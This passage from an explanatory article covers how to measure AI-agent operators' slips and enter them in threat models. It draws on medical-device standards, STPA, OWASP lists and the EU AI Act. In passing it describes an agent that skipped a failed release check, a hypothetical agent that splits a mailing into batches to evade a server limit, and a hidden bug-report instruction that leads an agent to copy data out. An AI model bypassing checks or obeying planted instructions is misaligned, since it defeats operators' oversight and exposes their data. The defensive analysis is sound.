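A company can also look for signs of slips in its own logs. A good model is the hospital measure that counts orders clinicians cancel and re-enter for another patient. It uses the correction to identify the slip, so nobody has to guess what the clinician intended.

| Signal | What it may reveal | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The operator undoes an action and repeats it within ten minutes with one detail changed | A wrong target or amount | A change of mind |
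| The operator interrupts within seconds of sending an instruction | An instruction sent too early or to the wrong session | The agent misunderstood |
| The operator changes the mode and immediately changes it back | A mode error | Curiosity about the settings |
| The operator approves a long command in under a second | Habitual approval | A command they know well |
| The automatic check blocks an action and the operator then names a different target | A slip that the check caught | A vague first instruction |

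Each signal needs checking before it is used as a count of slips. The hospital researchers phoned clinicians soon after the event, and an agent's interface can similarly offer three choices after an undo: "wrong target", "changed my mind" and "the agent misunderstood". The answer records the operator's intention while they still remember it.

Some signals can also change when the slip rate doesn't. If a designer makes the undo button easier to find, quick reversals will rise even if slips don't. The share of sessions blocked by an automatic check is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show how many of the blocks were right. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included such a block, and presents this as evidence that the check is useful.

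Near-miss reports, in which operators describe slips that did no harm, are more useful for learning how slips happen than for counting them. Voluntary reports in hospitals captured only a tiny fraction of wrong-patient orders, and public incident databases contain even fewer operator slips. But operators can report details that logs don't record, such as that two windows were the same colour or that a colleague had just asked a question. They will write more reports if the form takes under a minute and their manager doesn't use it to assign blame.

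These signals can gradually replace the assumptions in the estimate. Suppose the company in the example finds 40 quick reversals in a month, and operators confirm that 30 were wrong targets. The slip rate is then at least 1.5 in 1,000, since there may be other slips that operators didn't notice. With the other assumptions unchanged, the estimate rises from about 1 harmful slip a year to at least 1.5.

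## Entering slips in a threat model

An estimate of harmful slips is of little use until someone is responsible for reducing them. A team can assign that responsibility in its threat model, a structured list of the ways a system can cause harm, which the team uses to choose safeguards. Threat models for agents can easily omit the operator's slips.

In describing the design of auto mode in March 2026, Anthropic listed four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection (hostile text that hijacks the agent) and a misaligned model pursuing its own goal. Anthropic was not seeing misaligned models in practice at the time, though it tests for misalignment in every model it releases.

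Suppose an employee of the small online shop wants an agent to email next year's supplier costs to the 12 colleagues on a list called trade-team. Autocomplete suggests trade-customers first, the employee accepts it, and the agent sends the file to 1,800 customers. None of the four causes applies, because the agent did what the employee asked, had correct information about the list, read no hostile text and had no goal of its own.

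Anthropic defends against all four by blocking the action, but its checker lifts most blocks when the user has asked for exactly that action. In this example, Claude Code's absolute rule against sending private data outside might still stop the message if the checker classified the costs as private. The rule would not stop an ordinary announcement from going to the wrong list.

### A fifth cause or a condition

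A team could keep Anthropic's four causes and treat slips as a condition that makes them more likely or more harmful. Some slips fit that description. If an operator forgets to switch approvals back on, damage follows only if the agent later overreaches or reads a hostile file. Similarly, habitual approval causes damage only if the agent proposes something bad.

Choosing the wrong mailing list can expose a file without any other failure. If the threat model records slips only as conditions that contribute to other failures, a designer who works through the causes one by one will never consider the case where the agent works perfectly and customers still get the file.

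A slip needs its own entry if the harm would still occur when the agent does exactly what the operator entered and nobody attacks it. Otherwise, it belongs in the entry for the cause it contributes to. This test adds a fifth cause, which could be called a wrong instruction from an authorised operator. Its entry should cover mistakes as well as slips, since an employee who believes that trade-customers contains only staff will send the same message.

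### Where other methods put human error

Medical device makers have dealt with this question for much longer. In the international standard IEC 62366-1, a *use error* is a user's act or omission that leads to a result other than the maker intended or the user expected. Use errors count as part of normal use, so the maker has to assess and reduce the risks they create (IEC, 2015). The standard's process can identify risks from *abnormal use* but does not assess or reduce them.

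The US equivalent is the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, a nonbinding guidance document from 2016. The trade publication Medtec China notes that the FDA limits abnormal use to abuse or sabotage, while the IEC definition covers a much wider range of intentional acts. A slip is unintentional, so the maker can't exclude it under either definition. The difference matters when an operator knowingly turns off approvals to save time. The FDA's narrower exclusion seems better suited to agents, because a maker can foresee that many users will turn off checks that annoy them.

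An earlier edition of the device standard sorted use errors into slips, lapses and mistakes, but the 2015 edition dropped the scheme. Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, explains that the classes were not always clear or helpful. For example, people argued about whether a user who entered a laboratory value in the wrong unit had looked carelessly or hadn't known there were two units. The distinction is still worth keeping for agents where it changes the remedy. Making the employee type the intended recipients would help if they picked the wrong list by accident, but not if they were wrong about who was on it.

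*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) avoids the argument by starting from the action. Nancy Leveson developed it at MIT for systems where accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, diagrams who controls what, and asks how each control action could be unsafe. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, all of which apply to a person controlling an agent.

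| Type of unsafe control action | Example with the shop's mailing agent |
|---|---|
| Someone doesn't give a command that safety requires | The employee sees the wrong list on the screen and doesn't press Stop |
| Someone gives a command that creates a hazard | The employee sends the costs to trade-customers |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The employee announces a sale before the new prices are live |
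| The command stops too soon or continues too long | The permission to mail customers stays on after the campaign |

The analyst waits until then to ask why a person might do this. One standard explanation, which covers mode errors, is that the person's picture of the system no longer matches its state. The same four questions apply to the agent's commands to the mail server, so one analysis covers both overreach and slips. STPA produces no probabilities, so a team that wants to compare the cost of two safeguards must get them elsewhere.

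In computer security, the nearest term is the *unintentional insider*. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's CERT centre used it in 2013 for someone with authorised access who, without malicious intent, causes harm or makes later harm substantially more likely. The definition covers both the wrong mailing list and the forgotten approvals. It also makes slips part of the security team's work, which helps if that team owns the threat model. However, it classes a tired employee as an "insider threat", along with people who steal data.

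OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a top ten for AI agents in December 2025. The list includes hijacked goals, tool misuse, abuse of privileges and exploitation of people's trust in an agent, but has no entry for operators' slips. The closest is probably tool misuse, in which an agent uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe way, but here the agent used the mail tool exactly as the employee told it to. OWASP's separate list for language-model applications has an entry called "excessive agency", about systems with more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need. The remedies for excessive agency would limit the damage from many slips, because they apply whatever the reason for the wrong action.

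Microsoft's AI red team built a list of agent failures from threat modelling. Wang and colleagues note that the list includes ways of bypassing human approval but sorts failures by their effect on safe operation. They object more generally that categories from threat models describe what might happen instead of what recurs in use. But public incident records can't replace threat modelling for slips, because they rarely show what the operator intended. A team has to start with a list of possible slips and correct it using its own logs.

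### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make it a legal duty to consider human error in some agents, but only those that count as high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of such systems, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets credit, and safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk. The shop's mailing agent almost certainly would not, and neither would most coding agents.

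The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose. The provider must also evaluate the risks that may emerge under that use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This risk management process must continue throughout the system's life.

It isn't obvious whether a slip counts as intended use or misuse. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines misuse as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour. A recruiter who tells an agent to reject applicant 1047 instead of 1074 is arguably using it for its intended purpose, just with the wrong number. Either way, the provider has to evaluate the risk, though Article 9 limits this duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical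 information.

Article 9 also sets an order of preference. The provider should first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory text, adds that dealing with foreseeable misuse should not require extra training from the provider, though it encourages providers to consider it. A provider would have trouble defending a paragraph in the manual as its only safeguard against confusingly similar applicant numbers.

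Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias (over-reliance on a system's output), to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state". The safe-state requirement is useful for agents because they can leave a job half finished when they stop.

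The provision on automation bias is weaker. Habitual approval is one form of this bias, and an operator who knows about it can still approve the fortieth request out of habit. The Act doesn't say that a warning is enough, and other parts of Article 14 call for suitable interface tools, but a provider could still read the duty as requiring only a warning. For certain biometric identifications, the Act also requires two competent people to verify each match separately, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This helps only to the extent that the second person checks the match independently.

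None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products under Annex I. Providers also lack most of the technical standards that would show them how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then.

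In the Act, "operator" means a company or other body such as a provider, deployer or importer, and not necessarily the person typing instructions. A threat model written for a compliance file should therefore call that person something else, such as "user".

### An entry for a message to the wrong recipients

An entry for a slip needs to record the wrong action, what makes it likely, and what it can affect, because a team uses the last two to choose safeguards. The following format has nine fields. The numbers are assumptions for the shop, whose staff ask the agent to send about 3,000 group messages a year.

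| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operator act | Choosing the recipients of a group message |
| Slip | Description error: accepts trade-customers when meaning trade-team |
| Preconditions | The names begin alike; autocomplete offers the customers first; the agent can mail any list; staff can attach cost files |
| Rate | 3 in 1,000 messages, or 9 a year; borrowed from control rooms, so possibly ten times too high or too low |
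| Reach | 1,800 people outside the company; nobody can recall the message |
| Time to notice | About 25 minutes, when the first customer replies |
| Safeguard | New list names; the mail server refuses to send cost files outside the company; a ten-minute hold, with a notice that gives the list and the number of recipients |
| Remaining risk | Costs that someone pastes into the message itself; about 0.09 leaks a year |
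| Owner | The sales manager, who can rename lists and change the mail server's rules |

The remaining risk can be estimated by multiplying, as with the earlier estimate of harmful slips. If 5% of group messages contain confidential costs, the nine messages a year sent to the wrong list cause 0.45 leaks. Suppose the mail server's rule stops 70% of those and the hold catches 30% of the rest. That leaves 0.45 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.09 leaks a year, which is one every ten or eleven years. If the slip rate is ten times higher, there is about one leak a year. The calculation leaves out any benefit from the new names, because the shop has no evidence yet of how much they help.

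The hold catches so few errors because the message is sent after ten minutes, while employees would normally take 25 minutes to spot the error. Its value depends on the notice, which gives the employee a reason to look earlier. A longer hold would catch more errors but would also delay every correct message.

An entry like this can go out of date quickly, because a new default permission mode, list or connection can change the preconditions without anyone editing the threat model. The owner should review the entry after such changes as well as on a fixed date, and replace the borrowed rate once the shop has a few months of its own data. Wrong-list selections that leak nothing are useful data for this, since they will be far more common than leaks.

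### When a slip meets another cause

A slip that does no harm alone can disable a safeguard that another entry in the threat model relies on. Anthropic's defence against prompt injection, for example, has two layers, and an attack must get past both to succeed. One program scans what the agent reads and attaches a warning to anything that resembles an attempt to take control. A classifier that never sees what the agent read then judges the resulting action by what the user asked for and where any data would go.

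A setting partly determines what counts as outside. By default the classifier trusts only the code repository where the agent is working, and users can add their own organisations, storage and services. Suppose an engineer means to add the shop's own GitHub organisation but enters all of github.com. The mistake has no effect for six weeks, until the agent reads a bug report with a hidden instruction to copy the shop's configuration to a stranger's repository. The scanner may still catch the instruction, but if it doesn't, the classifier will probably treat that repository as a destination the user has declared trustworthy.

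Here the time it takes to notice a slip matters more than the number of slips. If staff make four such errors a year and each lasts 45 days, the trusted list is too wide for about 180 days, or half the year. A weekly check would find each error after three and a half days on average and cut the total to about 14 days. The entry for prompt injection should therefore list "the trusted destinations are correct" as an assumption, with a check and an owner.

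Correcting a slip may not fully undo the exposure it caused. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, Microsoft's Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private. Someone who accidentally makes a repository public, even for an hour, should assume that any passwords in it are no longer secret and replace them.

An overreaching agent can also make a slip worse by removing the sign that would have revealed it. Suppose the shop's mail server refuses any message to more than 500 people, and an employee who means to email the 12-member team picks trade-customers by accident. An agent that stops and reports the refusal gives the employee an excellent chance to notice the mistake. An overreaching agent might instead divide the 1,800 addresses into four batches of 450 and send them all. Anthropic's incident log contains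 a similar response to an obstacle. After a check failed before a software release, the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

A threat model that treats the employee's slip and the agent's overreach as separate problems will probably underestimate both, because it rates the slip as if the limit will stop a large mailing and the overreach as if the employee's request was sound. A daily limit on total recipients would stop a mailing sent in batches. It would also help if the mail server sent its refusal directly to the employee, who would then not depend on the agent to report it.

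Ten slips and Anthropic's four causes make 40 pairs, but most add nothing, so the team doesn't need to write an entry for each. A pair is worth keeping if one failure removes a safeguard or warning sign that the other entry depends on.

### Attackers and uncertain rates

A security team might object that working on slips leaves less time for defending against attackers. An attacker looks for the weakest point, adapts when a defence works and tries again, whereas an employee who picks the wrong list does none of this. The worst attacks are also likely to do more harm than the worst slips.

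A threat model should include slips even when other work comes first. If an agent reads messages from strangers, holds private data and can send data out, a team with one free day should spend it on that risk. But Anthropic, for example, tuned its classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, neither of which involves an attacker, because it had real examples of them. Narrow credentials, spending limits and backups protect against both attacks and slips, and an entry for a common slip can help justify adding them.

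Attackers also exploit slips. Some register package names one letter away from a popular one and wait for programmers to mistype it. A team that knows which names its staff confuse also knows which ones an attacker would imitate. But clearer list names and a convenient undo button do little against someone who is trying to do damage, so a team shouldn't count them as security controls.

A different objection is that nobody knows how often people slip. Course notes from Calvin University's *Safety* put the chance of a slip at 1% to 5% for each step of a learned procedure, though they stress that it depends on context. SPAR-H, a method from nuclear safety, starts at one error in 1,000 actions, which is 10 to 50 times lower. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) leaves out human reliability analysis, partly because its assumptions come from purely technical systems and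 don't suit people very well.

According to Woods and Cook in *Perspectives on Human Error*, researchers are very weak at predicting when and how often people will err, but often good at predicting the kind of error. Most of the fields in a threat model entry depend on the kind of error, so the team can find the similar list names, rename them and assign an owner without knowing how often the slip happens.

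The rate matters when a safeguard is expensive, and even then a rough range may be enough. Suppose the mail server's rule and the hold cost the shop £2,000 a year and prevent about 0.36 leaks a year. They pay for themselves if a leak costs more than about £5,600. If the true rate is ten times lower, the break-even point rises to £56,000. A shop that would lose £100,000 in supplier discounts from a leak should buy them either way, while one that would lose £20,000 needs better data on the rate before deciding.

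Data on slip rates may not take long to collect. At a slip rate of 5%, 150 messages a year would go to the wrong people, and someone would surely have complained. Attack rates are at least as uncertain, and they can change as soon as an attacker learns of a weakness, yet threat models still include attackers.

### Whether the list blames operators

The most serious objection comes from researchers who studied accidents for decades and came to distrust the term "human error". Woods and colleagues argue that an error is a symptom of trouble in the wider system and should be where an investigation starts. They cite surveys that attributed 70% to 75% of anaesthesia incidents and more than 70% of aviation incidents to people. Such figures make people look like the problem, and organisations tend to respond with discipline, stricter procedures or more automation.

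An early example is from 1796, when the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant, Kinnebrook, because their observations didn't match. Another astronomer, Bessel, later found that observers in general differed widely. The method required them to combine what they saw through the telescope with the sound of a clock, and people did this differently, so dismissing Kinnebrook hadn't made the method more reliable.

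A closer parallel to interface design is Fitts and Jones's 1947 study of how pilots used the cockpit. Investigators had blamed pilots for a series of military crashes. Fitts and Jones found that pilots quite often misread instruments or operated the wrong control, especially when busy. The layout of the displays and controls caused these errors, so changing it changed how pilots performed. Pilots caught many of the errors in time, and the rest usually led to disaster only in combination with something else.

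Woods and Cook add that people who know how a case ended judge it unfairly. In one study, anaesthetists rated identical care as substandard more often when it was described with a bad outcome than with a neutral one. Other experiments found that people overestimate what they would have foreseen, even after being warned about this tendency. Once 1,800 customers have read the costs, it is easy to see that the employee should have checked the list, but that morning it was one of 3,000 routine choices a year.

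Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, has made the same case to a wider audience. Dekker contrasts an old view, that safe systems need protection from unreliable people, with a new one, that people create safety while balancing conflicting goals in imperfect systems. Investigators should therefore ask why an action made sense to the person at the time. Amazon's "user error" explanation of the Kiro outage stops too early, because it leaves out why the role was too broad.

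The research doesn't support leaving operators' slips out of a threat model. Fitts and Jones had to collect pilots' errors before they could trace them to the cockpit. *Behind Human Error* is mainly about how people form intentions, and sets slips aside partly because others had already covered them extensively. The book also doesn't fully solve the problem of blame. Its foreword is a parable in which some supposedly enlightened people blame the managers and designers instead of the operator. The designers reply that they followed the rules of their profession, and both they and the managers protest that they didn't know what the consequences would be. Hindsight can be unfair to managers and designers as well as to the operator.

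A threat model has one advantage over an accident report, which is that its authors write it before anything has happened. They don't yet know which of 3,000 messages will go wrong, so they are less tempted to ask why somebody wasn't paying attention. They can still fall into the habit, as in this version of the entry:

> Cause: employee selects wrong list through carelessness. Safeguard: remind staff to check recipients. Owner: sales staff.

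The criticism by Woods, Cook and Dekker changes nearly every part of the entry. "Cause" becomes "starting event", since the slip does harm only because the names are alike and the agent can mail any list. The same change would suit the proposed fifth cause, a wrong instruction from an authorised operator. The team must fill in the preconditions before it proposes a safeguard, and "carelessness" doesn't count as a precondition because nobody can redesign it. A reminder can't be the only safeguard. The owner must have the authority to change a precondition, which the sales staff don't have.

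The entry also shouldn't record who made the slip or how many each employee makes, because staff who expect a tally will report fewer near misses. After a real incident, the team should add what the employee could see when choosing, which in this case was a box with "trade-" typed in it and a menu with the customers at the top.
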